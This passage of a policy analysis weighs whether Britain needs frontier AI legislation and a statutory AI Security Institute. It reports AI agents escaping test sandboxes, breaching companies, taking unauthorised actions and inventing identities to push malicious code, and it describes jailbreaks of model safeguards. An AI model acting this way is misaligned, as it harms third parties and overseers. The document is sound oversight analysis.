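The two designs are more compatible than their supporters' rivalry suggests. The Joint Committee's general scheme already includes compulsory model testing and a statutory footing for AISI. A government could pass those provisions first and add duties on employers and public services later. The committee's proposed ban on AI that may escape human control would be harder to include, because ministers had rejected a ban on superintelligence six days before the report appeared. Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, had introduced the bill they rejected.

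In the June debate, Lord Harper, a Conservative, suggested a simpler addition, a short law that would require existing regulators to apply common AI principles but create no new regulator. A frontier bill could include that duty without taking on copyright or prior approval. Including it might also win over some peers who would otherwise try to widen the bill. But the duty would not help in fields that have no regulator, so Holmes's authority, or something like it, would still have to find those fields and assign responsibility for them.

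The two camps compete most directly over the new regulator. The Commons business committee wants one that can judge whether a training run is safe, while the Joint Committee wants one that can also handle individual complaints about biased decisions. One organisation could eventually do both jobs, but it would have to hire different experts for each, and ministers would have to choose which work to fund first.

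## The case against a new bill

Ministers tell supporters of one Act for all AI that existing regulators can deal with most of it. They tell supporters of a frontier law that companies already let AISI test the most important models without being required to. They also say that detailed rules would be premature, and some of their allies say that bad rules would drive companies away. Much of this is reasonable, but the arguments are stronger against a broad law than a narrow one.

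### Regulating AI where people use it

Lord Leong gave peers the standard version of the policy on 8 January 2026. He said that AI has uses in every part of the economy, so "most AI should be regulated at the point of use". Data protection and equality law already apply when a system helps to decide who gets a job or a loan.

Narayan gave a fuller version of the argument seven weeks later, in the hearing transcribed in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Narayan said that a company has the same legal responsibilities whether it uses AI or linear regression, an old statistical method that fits a line to data. An employer who discriminates is liable either way. A special law would have to define AI, and could then treat two employers differently for the same unfair decision because they had bought different software.

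Existing regulators also know their sectors. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) warned in *AI & Human Rights*, a commentary for the law firm Brabners, that a single regulator could end up with one-size-fits-all rules for sectors that use AI very differently, such as hospitals and law firms.

The hearing also exposed the policy's main weakness, which is that regulators have little power to block a risky AI system before anybody uses it. When Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked which regulators could do so, Narayan could name only the conditions on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Chakrabarti said the Act had removed most of the earlier restrictions on such decisions, and that three regulators had told the committee they could not approve or refuse a new AI product. Narayan replied that people kept the right to know about an automated decision, contest it and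 ask for human intervention. He accepted that regulators mostly act after release, and said AI was more like the internet than a medicine.

Onwurah then asked about a review of gaps in AI regulation that a Commons committee had requested in 2023. Narayan, the minister responsible for the policy, said he had "not seen a single look" of that kind. His department had found one gap, chatbots that fell outside the Online Safety Act, and had moved to close it. Existing regulators may well be enough for most uses of AI, but Narayan could not say whether those outside his department had looked for other gaps.

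Leong's claim was only about "most" AI. When Clement-Jones (2026) asked in *AI Systems* whether the policy gave a "free pass" to the developers of general AI, Leong answered that ministers were still working out whether to regulate models, data or infrastructure. A government could leave recruitment software to the equality regulator and still put duties on the companies that build frontier models, which is roughly what Labour promised in 2024. The argument for regulating AI at the point of use is therefore a serious objection to Lord Holmes's bill but barely weakens the case for a narrow one.

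### Testing models without a legal right

Narayan made a different argument against a frontier law on 8 July 2026, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), after the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard asked whether it was satisfactory that AISI could not compel companies to hand over their models.

Narayan considered legislation "secondary to the outcome" he wanted, which was for Britain to be the best place in the world to check models before release. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had a working legal right to do this. Yet Britain was the only country besides the United States testing unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies cooperated because AISI's testers were good at their jobs. He asked why ministers should replace an arrangement that was working.

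This is ministers' best argument against a narrow law, because it is about frontier models and anyone can check it against what happens. Maynard did so, and said that AISI had been unable to verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had produced only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a shortened testing period. Narayan disputed this and offered the committee more detail on what he called a "pretty full set of evaluations".

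But he also called Britain's access "very tenuous". Two months later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without an AISI test. If the outcome is what matters, as Narayan said, this worse outcome is a reason to reconsider the method.

In February he saw no reason to think that changing AISI's legal status would improve its access, but he planned to keep the question under review. By July he was "not at all ruling out" putting it on a statutory footing.

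### What were ministers waiting for?

In the January debate Leong said that, without a shared scientific understanding of advanced AI, governments might underreact to threats or overcorrect and harm innovation. Rough (2026) noted in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that researchers still dispute what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. If Parliament made the wrong test compulsory, companies would spend money passing it and the public might feel safer than it was.

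Ministers never said how much evidence would be enough, but they did give reasons for waiting, which can be compared with what happened next.

| What ministers wanted first | What happened next |
|---|---|
| To test and understand AI before regulating it (Starmer, January 2025) | In July 2026 Narayan told MPs that Britain had the deepest public-sector understanding of frontier models in the world |
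| To work out with "the community" which level to regulate (Leong, January 2026) | The government never opened its promised consultation on a bill |
| Signs of real-world risk that existing law did not cover (Narayan, February 2026) | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Burnham said attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions in November |
| Agreement on common international principles (Burnham, November 2026) | Burnham hopes to reach agreement in November 2027 |

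By its own account, the government has met Starmer's condition. Meeting Leong's condition depended partly on ministers, since a consultation would have been the obvious way to ask the community.

It is harder to say whether Narayan's has been met. The attack on the department was already a crime, and the public does not know which tools the attackers used, so it is unclear whether a duty on frontier developers would have prevented it. Burnham also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). Some of that rise may have come from victims looking harder for AI. The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence of a gap, because it involved a developer's own agents during a test, a stage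 at which British regulators have little say.

Burnham set his condition after the others had started to look satisfied. The timing doesn't prove bad faith, since he was a new Prime Minister and the problem had grown. But ministers have never attached a date or a measurable threshold to any of these conditions, so it is hard to tell whether they are delaying a bill or refusing one.

They have also become less able to argue that the danger is remote. In February Narayan welcomed a shift in international talks away from what he called "super long-term risk" and towards the harms people were already experiencing. In a speech in October, he said the world was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence".

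How long to wait should also depend on how bad the harm could be. In July Maynard quoted a government report, *AI Scenarios 2030*, which said that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms" without government intervention. Narayan answered that this was one low-probability scenario among several, but that he took it very seriously because the impact would be so great. He proposed research, investment and stronger defences, which are sensible whether or not Parliament legislates but don't explain why a legal duty to report a dangerous incident should wait. Sobel objected, according to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*, that a government which waits and sees in such a fast-moving industry will recognise the growing risks too late.

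### Can Parliament keep up?

A minister who accepted the evidence might still worry that an Act would be out of date by the time it took effect. Darren Jones, then Starmer's chief secretary, said on the BBC's *Question Time* in 2026 that technology develops very quickly while democracies legislate very slowly, and that the Online Safety Act had taken eight years, according to LBC's *Darren Jones says Westminster must get better at governing* (2026). He accused the European Union of trying to predict outcomes, regulating badly and stopping innovation altogether.

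But slow lawmaking is also a reason to start early. The Crime and Policing Act took 14 months to get through Parliament. A frontier AI bill introduced in early 2025 that took as long would have become law in spring 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in.

Jones's solution was legislation that gave ministers powers in advance, so that they could change the rules on chatbots without another full bill. The Conservative peer Lord Davies of Gower called the result "the mother of all Henry VIII powers", which let ministers themselves rewrite Acts of Parliament. His complaint is fair, and it could also apply to a flexible frontier law. But a government that has taken such a power over chatbots can't easily claim that statutes are too rigid for AI.

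Narayan prefers to talk about institutions, and in his October speech he recalled that the early laws protecting children in factories achieved little until the state created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. This is a good argument for having AISI and funding it properly, but not against legislation, because Parliament created the inspectorate by statute and gave the inspectors a legal right to enter the mills, whereas AISI's staff have to ask permission.

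### What the companies want

Ludlam and colleagues report a fear in the technology sector that too much regulation would stifle innovation, since developers keep updating AI products after release. Requiring fresh approval for every update would be very expensive. It would be much cheaper to require it only for major changes, although companies and regulators would argue about what counted as major.

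Baroness Stowell, a Conservative peer, was more worried about small firms. In the debate on Holmes's first bill, excerpted in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*, she warned that extensive rules could protect the market power of the largest companies and "throttle domestic industry". She argued for proportionate regulation and wanted quick action on some risks, including cyberattacks and discrimination.

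The largest companies have mostly asked for consistent rules across countries. Senior executives from Meta and Microsoft gave evidence on the same day as Narayan in February, and Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reported that technology companies would welcome more harmonised global standards. A company that sells the same model in dozens of countries would save substantial sums by following one set of rules. This position also suits companies that would prefer no new national law, because global agreements take years.

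At least two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, now support binding rules in principle. Amodei's November proposals include measures to manage the pace of frontier development, which is more than Burnham asked for. Neither company's position amounts to support for a particular British bill, but ministers can no longer assume that the whole industry would oppose a frontier law. The small firms Stowell worried about would probably fall outside it.

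### Would a law drive investment away?

The fear of losing investment has probably influenced ministers more than any other industry argument. A company can respond to a costly law by moving staff, building data centres elsewhere, or launching its products in Britain late or not at all.

Companies do sometimes release AI products later in some markets than in others. Google released Bard, its first chatbot, in Britain in March 2023 but waited until July to release it in the European Union, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. In 2024 Apple delayed its AI features in the EU for months and blamed competition law. But these cases involved rules on personal data and market power, so they are weak evidence of how a duty to test models for dangerous capabilities would affect launches.

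The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture investment in European technology firms fell relative to investment in American ones after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. That law applies to almost every business, so the finding is a warning for anyone drafting a law that covers every user of AI. A law covering only a few very rich developers would not impose the same costs on start-ups.

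The evidence on frontier rules themselves is thinner. California has required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters there. The law is fairly light, though, and a developer could not escape it just by moving its head office. In February 2025 Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France, which is covered by the EU's AI Act. That was about three times the sum American companies announced during Trump's visit that September to Britain, which the Act does not cover. France also has plenty of nuclear power, and companies don't always spend what they announce, so the comparison shows only that investors will promise very large sums to a country with AI legislation.

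Ministers often credit other causes. In July Narayan said that AI growth zones, where the government speeds up permission for data centres, had attracted more than £28 billion of private money. He attributed this to faster planning and permits. On *Question Time* with Jones, Julia Lopez, the Conservative technology spokeswoman, mentioned the cost of employing people and the price of energy before complaining about regulatory uncertainty.

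Narayan also told the committee that none of the three companies AISI tests was incorporated in Britain or trained its models there. That overstates the point, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and in February he had boasted that many of the people working on Google's Gemini models were based there. A careless frontier law would mainly put those research jobs at risk, since Britain has much less frontier model training to lose.

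### Would safeguards increase adoption?

Supporters of legislation make the opposite economic claim. Clement-Jones (2025), in *AI regulation does not stifle innovation*, wrote that balancing human potential with machines was possible and necessary. *Guardrails for growth*, by a Commons committee, predicts that safeguards will increase trust and therefore adoption, especially among small businesses, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

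Ministers accept much of this. Blair McDougall, a business minister who appeared with Narayan in July, said that Britain had no regulatory framework for autonomous ships. He argued that supervised trials could provide regulatory certainty and so attract investment. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) claimed that the government's AI security package "gives investors and innovators confidence to build here". The package is mostly public spending, but the same reasoning would apply equally to clear safety rules.

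None of these people has measured the effect. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's £400 billion estimate covers AI as a whole. Nobody has calculated how much of it depends on a safety law, or how much such a law might cost.

A lack of trust is also only one of the things holding businesses back. McDougall told the Business and Trade Committee that many firms already use AI, but in a shallow way. He mentioned a lack of trust, poor support and the fear of being tied to a supplier. John Cooper, a Conservative member of the committee, described a well-known company that had asked Newcastle University to "give us AI" without knowing what it wanted the AI to do. A frontier law would have neither helped nor hindered that company.

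Neither side can therefore quantify its claim. Evidence from data protection law gives some support to the investment argument against a badly designed general AI law. Applied to a narrow law, the argument is mostly a guess about how a few companies would react, and two of them have asked for binding rules.

### Opposing a bill and considering "targeted interventions"

Ministers have firmly rejected a ban on superintelligence and have shown no interest in a single law covering all AI. They have been much less definite about duties on frontier developers. In September they said they were exploring targeted action on national-security risks, and Burnham has since acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough as AI improves, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026).

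"Targeted" can mean almost anything from a single clause to a full frontier bill. Ministers have already used Acts on other subjects to deal with chatbots and to ban tools that make fake nude images. Each of these measures addresses a specific harm, and none requires frontier developers to test their models or report what goes wrong. The Commons business committee also asks for "targeted legislative and regulatory interventions", but wants them alongside a regulator that could stop a model's release.

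Ministers could therefore accept targeted intervention and still refuse nearly everything supporters of a frontier law want. The clause they proposed in October for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the best indication of what they mean by targeted intervention. If it becomes law with the broad inspection powers one journalist described, the government will have accepted the principle of regulating frontier developers by statute while declining to introduce an AI bill.

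## Whether voluntary cooperation is enough

Narayan defends the present arrangement by arguing that it already gives Britain what a law would, which is early access to the most important models. Whether this is true depends on what the companies hand over, how long AISI has to test it, and what the companies do when AISI finds a problem.

### How a voluntary test works

AISI and the developer agree the terms of access, so the developer can limit what it shares. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends standard names for three levels of access. Black-box testers can only send requests and read the answers, much as a customer would. White-box testers can also examine the model's inner workings, and grey-box testers get something in between.

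AISI often gets more access than a customer would. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in 2025 that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, versions the public never saw, and internal security information. They also worked with early safeguards and with data from classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for misuse. Testers can find a classifier's gaps much faster when they know how it works.

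The timing of AISI's testing matters because a developer can change its safeguards most easily before launch. AISI can still find weaknesses afterwards, but by then the public is already using the model.

AISI reports its findings to the developer and publishes some of them. Its staff are under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint. The titles and summaries in AISI's list of publications name only about a dozen models, so an outsider would struggle to check most of its work. The developer publishes other results in its own system card, a long document about a model's abilities and risks.

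Relying on voluntary cooperation hasn't stopped AISI from publishing unwelcome results. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other people's systems rely on.

The developer alone then decides whether to release the model, as Anthropic did when it held back Mythos Preview.

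### What companies fixed

In an April 2026 exchange published by UK Parliament, Narayan said that over 30 models had been tested and that AISI's findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment", but he gave no examples of these changes.

AI companies have cooperated voluntarily to some extent. Whittaker reported in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that in autumn 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described their voluntary work with AISI and its American counterpart. Anthropic said it had fixed a flaw that let government testers get past an early filter by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the material. A broader attack led the company to redesign its safeguards instead of just patching them. OpenAI said AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering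 fixes.

This is the best evidence for the voluntary system, because it describes specific faults and what the companies did about them. The companies have an interest in looking cooperative, but they had to admit that their filters had failed.

AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports how long AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The improvement isn't all due to AISI, since the companies also test their own safeguards.

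Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* noted that AISI's testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried. Two months later, AISI published an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. So a safeguard that takes a skilled person hours to get past may fail quickly against an automated attack.

The record supports ministers' claim that voluntary testing leads to real fixes, but it doesn't show how often AISI finds a serious weakness that the company leaves unfixed.

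### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Advocates of a law say this happened in June 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The model has roughly the abilities of Anthropic's restricted Mythos models, but it has extra safeguards that block cybersecurity requests or pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 at the same time, but only for approved organisations.

A week later, a peer told the Lords that AISI had found ways round both models' safeguards before launch. The peer said these included weaknesses that could let someone get instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have a statutory power to delay or prevent a launch, according to the exchange UK Parliament published.

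The minister replied that AISI had tested both models and that the government had advised companies on their defences. She repeated the usual argument for relying on existing regulators, and neither confirmed nor disputed the peer's account of what AISI had found.

AISI's findings appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* also reported them. AISI tested the version Anthropic was about to launch. Within a few hours, its testers found a way past the cyber safeguards for single requests, and after about two days they had extended it to some multi-step tasks. They did not get the model to complete a long attack from start to finish.

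The peer was right that AISI had found ways round Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that Anthropic went ahead with the launch. The peer's claim about dangerous substances is unconfirmed. The AISI findings that SC Media reported were all about cybersecurity, and the minister said nothing to support the claim.

It is harder to judge whether Anthropic should have waited. The company concluded that breaking its cyber safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible. It had invited the public to try, and about 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak and only two narrow ones. AISI's specialists made faster progress, as one would expect given their experience. But AISI warned that the time its testers needed did not measure how Fable 5 compared with other models.

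A known way to bypass a system's safeguards can't be enough to block its release, because that rule would have blocked every system covered by the *Trends Report*. A legal power to stop a release would need a standard for how easily someone could bypass the safeguards and how much damage they could then do, but the peer did not propose one.

The stronger complaint is that AISI has too little time to test. AISI called its results interim and said they came from "a compressed testing window", during which it also had to adapt its methods to long tasks. Maynard later raised the same problem with Narayan. Parliament could require a minimum testing period, or make a developer wait for AISI's final results before launching, without giving AISI a veto.

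Three days after the launch, the American government ordered Anthropic to deny the models to all foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone to avoid compliance problems, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The government acted partly because it disagreed with the company over a perceived security flaw. It's unclear whether this was the weakness AISI had found.

The American government later lifted the restrictions after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered it more early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The order was a crude remedy because it cut off law-abiding customers around the world. But the American government could compel Anthropic to act, while UK ministers could only say that they were monitoring the situation.

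### When AISI gets no early access

The argument over Fable 5 was about what should follow a test. AISI has also missed the chance to test important models before launch.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone on 25 March 2025 without publishing a safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025) drew attention to this two weeks later in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google had told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". It published a short report on 16 April and a fuller one on 28 April, which mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

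Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind on 29 August of breaking its promises from the Seoul summit. Their letter, published by PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt frontier development, called the delay in safety reporting "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The parliamentarians wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the government bodies and other outsiders involved in testing.

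Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI". Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after the release, although the reply suggests that AISI had checked the model before launch.

The Seoul commitments, as quoted in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, required companies to assess the risks before deploying a model and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Companies also had to explain how governments took part in testing, "if at all". Google could therefore launch a model without AISI testing it first and still comply with the Seoul text, although this is hard to reconcile with the earlier Bletchley promise to let governments test models before release.

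The parliamentarians had a stronger case on disclosure. Google had promised to explain the role of governments, but it answered only after five months and direct questions from journalists. The commitments set no deadline, but a safety report is most useful to people who are deciding whether to use a model, and Google had already offered this model to all its free users.

Nobody has shown that the late report caused any harm. Google concluded in the fuller version that the model's hacking abilities had improved significantly but were not yet dangerous. Other companies also fell short. TIME reported that OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and that xAI still had none for Grok 4, which it had released in July.

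The voluntary relationship then improved. AISI and Google DeepMind signed a new research agreement in December 2025, and by mid-2026 Narayan was listing the company among those that gave AISI early access. The letter may have helped, although neither side has said so.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 was different because another government was involved. The US government's request to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had tested them came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed it to Bloomberg.

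Anthropic's explanation was that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. That is less convincing because Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 to ordinary customers, and the two have the same underlying model, according to eWeek.

The interruption was short (17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri), and AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. De Zoete told MPs that AISI could still test models that represented jumps in capability across the industry. That may be good enough for most purposes, but AISI can't know whether a model it never received represented such a jump.

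Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, gave another example in the Commons, saying that AISI's pre-release work had not prevented xAI's chatbot, Grok, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. According to Westminster Brief, Narayan replied that many of the images were already illegal. The example is weak evidence against voluntary testing, since AISI does not mainly test for such images. It is a better argument for enforcing existing law or giving AISI a wider remit.

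### The agents that escaped during tests

In summer 2026, several AI agents (systems that act on their own) reached real computers while their developers or outside specialists were still testing them. Most of this dispute, however, assumes the danger begins when a company releases a model.

In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents were looking for solutions to the test when they exploited an unknown flaw in the system meant to contain them. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three companies during cybersecurity evaluations. On 6 August, Meta disclosed that a badly configured test had let one of its models exploit an outside service.

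AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July, when its staff ran 122 tests and recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented online identities to persuade one of its maintainers. The attempt failed, and AISI identified no real-world harm.

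AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do. Ordinary customers would not normally have this combination. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* described the test networks as sandboxes, closed environments built to resemble company systems.

These incidents strengthened the case for legislation but also changed what a useful law would contain. A duty to hand over a finished model shortly before launch would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents escaped during a test. More compulsory testing could add to the risk if the testers' systems were insecure. AISI accepted that its systems needed work, and on 1 October it described the security changes it had made and those still to come.

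The incidents are therefore better evidence for rules on containment and incident reporting than for compulsory pre-release testing. Containment and incident reporting are two of the ten gaps that the Commons business committee identified. But a reporting rule would depend on developers noticing what their agents do, and OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

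GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance* argued in August that the incidents had made Britain's regulatory framework look "untenable", but the incidents alone don't justify so strong a conclusion. British rules had little chance of preventing an American company's agents from attacking a company based in New York, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI all disclosed what had happened without a British law requiring it. But nobody outside a laboratory can tell how many similar incidents it has kept quiet, and the Commons committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee disclosure.

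### Would compulsion make companies less open?

The main argument against compulsion is that AISI could lose the most useful help it gets from companies. They now give it early prototypes, unreleased versions and details of how their filters work. A law could require them to provide "the model", but a legal duty to volunteer a helpful explanation or admit a worry would be much harder to write.

If a bad result could lead to a ban or a fine, a company would have a reason to share less with AISI. Its lawyers might check every answer, and its engineers might wait until a model was nearly finished before showing it to anyone. AISI could then find fewer weaknesses, even with a guaranteed right to test. The Tony Blair Institute warned in 2024 that turning AISI into a regulator would threaten its position as a trusted technical body.

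That is a good reason to separate testing from punishment. It is a weaker objection to a simple right of access, which AISI might use only when a company refused to cooperate. Most companies could carry on as before, knowing that they could no longer refuse.

When Labour ministers still planned a bill, they said that a statutory footing would strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In British aviation, airlines must report serious safety incidents, and staff can also voluntarily raise concerns through a separate confidential scheme. AI companies might not behave in the same way, but the aviation example shows that a legal duty to report need not stop people from speaking openly.

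The American order of June 2026 is some evidence that pressure can increase access, since Anthropic offered Washington more access afterwards. Britain couldn't count on the same result, because the United States is Anthropic's home country and had just cut off its newest products.

In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* called for statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach. Ministers have moved only partly towards that position. In August 2026 Narayan said, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, that the government would consider regulation if the present arrangements stopped protecting the public, but he did not say what would count as failure.

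The government could settle much of the argument by publishing a short record for each major model. It would list when AISI asked for access, when it received the model, which version it got, how long the testers had, and whether they finished. It would also give the number of serious weaknesses that remained at launch, without describing them. A law on testing would add little if companies nearly always provided enough time and fixed what AISI found, but the case for compulsion would be strong if AISI often ran out of time or companies often launched with serious weaknesses unresolved.

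Europe will provide a useful comparison because the same companies will have to deal with both the UK's voluntary system and the EU's binding AI rules, more of which took effect in August 2026. The worry that binding rules make companies less candid will look justified if they give European officials late and minimal access while continuing to show AISI their prototypes, and exaggerated if both get similar access.

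The evidence so far supports giving AISI a guaranteed right of access, with enough time to test, more strongly than it supports an automatic ban on models that do badly. AISI got its best results through cooperation, and most of that cooperation could continue under a right of access. Fable 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mythos 5.1 are only three cases, but in each the company decided how much AISI could do before launch.

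## Whether the institute should itself become the regulator

Parliament would have to write AISI into law to give it a right of access. In the AI plan he wrote for the government, Matt Clifford asked ministers to keep supporting AISI and help it grow. The UK government agreed in its formal response of January 2025, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), and added that it "intends to establish AISI as a statutory body."

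### What became of the pledge

Kyle had first made the promise six months earlier, on 26 July 2024, when he told MPs that the planned frontier law would put the institute on a statutory footing and give it "a permanent remit" (UK Parliament, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2024). He did not explain what this would let AISI do that it couldn't do already. The Society for Computers & Law reported that the aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, which doesn't sound like a plan for a regulator.

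The government put "Spring 2025" beside the January pledge. The same entry also covered AISI's funding and a consultation, so the date may not have been a deadline for the statute. No bill appeared that spring.

On 10 July 2025 an MP asked whether Kyle planned to give AISI statutory powers. Clark, a junior minister in his department, replied eight days later but neither answered the question nor mentioned AISI. She cited Clifford's plan in support of regulating most AI at the point of use, although the government had made its promise about AISI in its response to the same plan.

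Clark did not withdraw the promise. The MP had asked about powers and the government had promised only a statutory body, so she could have repeated the promise while declining to offer any powers. She did neither, which suggests ministers no longer wanted to draw attention to the promise.

In January 2026 the UK government announced, in a progress report listed under its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, that it had met its commitments on 38 of the plan's 50 actions. The total is a poor measure of progress on the pledge, because ministers could do what Clifford had asked by funding AISI, without any Act. By July Narayan would only decline to rule out a statutory footing, and 10 Downing Street did not mention one when it published Burnham's guardrails in November.

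No minister appears to have publicly withdrawn the pledge, but it has weakened. In January 2025 the government said it intended to take this step, but 18 months later the responsible minister would say only that it was possible.

### Three meanings of "statutory"

Part of the trouble is that people use the phrase "statutory footing" for three different things:

- A statutory research body would do what AISI does now, but ministers would need Parliament's agreement to abolish it or change its purpose.
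- A research body with a right of access could also require developers to hand over models and information.
- A regulator could set rules, punish companies that broke them and stop a release.

The Tony Blair Institute suggested the National Data Guardian as a model for AISI. The Guardian advises on the use of patients' data and is independent of the health department by law, but the Information Commissioner's Office holds the enforcement powers. Parliament made the post statutory in 2018 through a backbencher's bill with government support, so a law this limited need not take up much of a parliamentary session.

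UK aviation has a separate investigator and regulator. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch can demand evidence after a crash and recommend changes, but it can't ground an airline, as the Civil Aviation Authority can.

Campaigners have sometimes read more into the pledge than it contained. In its 2025 brief, ControlAI proposed turning AISI into a licensing regulator and said the government had already promised "such a move from advisory to statutory body". Ministers had promised to make AISI a statutory body, but not to give it the power to license or prohibit anything. The title of a little-noticed UK Parliament petition, *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body*, is almost identical to the wording of the pledge, but the petitioner wanted AISI to be able to block dangerous models.

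### If a developer refused access

Suppose a developer gives AISI an early version of a model, and the testers find that it can plan and carry out attacks on water companies. The developer says it has fixed the problem but refuses to let AISI test the finished version, which it plans to launch in ten days. AISI's staff still think the model is unsafe.

Today, AISI can ask again and send the developer its evidence. It can warn ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre so that water companies have time to prepare, and it can publish whatever its non-disclosure agreements permit. Ministers can complain in public. The developer can ignore all of this and launch on the tenth day. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had such cases in mind when it wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ".

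If AISI were a statutory research body, the developer could still refuse and launch, but AISI could object more safely. The Act could require it to publish a warning whenever it believed a serious danger remained. Ministers hoping for investment from the same company could cut the institute's budget if they disliked the warning, but they could not close it or rewrite its purpose.

With a right of access, AISI could serve a notice demanding the finished version and test whether the fix worked. If the developer refused, AISI could ask a court to order it to comply, and the court could punish it for disobeying. But ten days is very little time for a lawsuit, so the developer could launch before the court ruled, unless the Act made it wait. Even if AISI got the model in time and broke the safeguards again, it could report the result but not prevent the launch.

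An American proposal for compulsory testing has much the same weakness, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Government testers could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the testers missed their deadline. The rule would therefore be only as strong as the testing agency's staffing allowed. Even with a legal right of access, an understaffed AISI could likewise fail to finish its tests before a model was released.

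As a regulator, AISI could forbid a model's launch until it had tested the finished version. It could also allow a limited launch, perhaps to approved customers only, and fine the developer for going beyond it. If the developer appealed, AISI would have to persuade a court that its tests were sound and that the model broke a rule the developer could have known about beforehand. In ControlAI's version, a new AI Security Board, advised by a group of scientists, would set the main thresholds and could order a model's shutdown.

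The Commons committee would reach a similar result with two organisations. AISI would test the model and pass its findings to a separate regulator, which would decide whether to stop the launch.

### The American bill

Congress is considering the most modest of these changes for AISI's American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* reports that members of both parties have introduced such legislation in both chambers.

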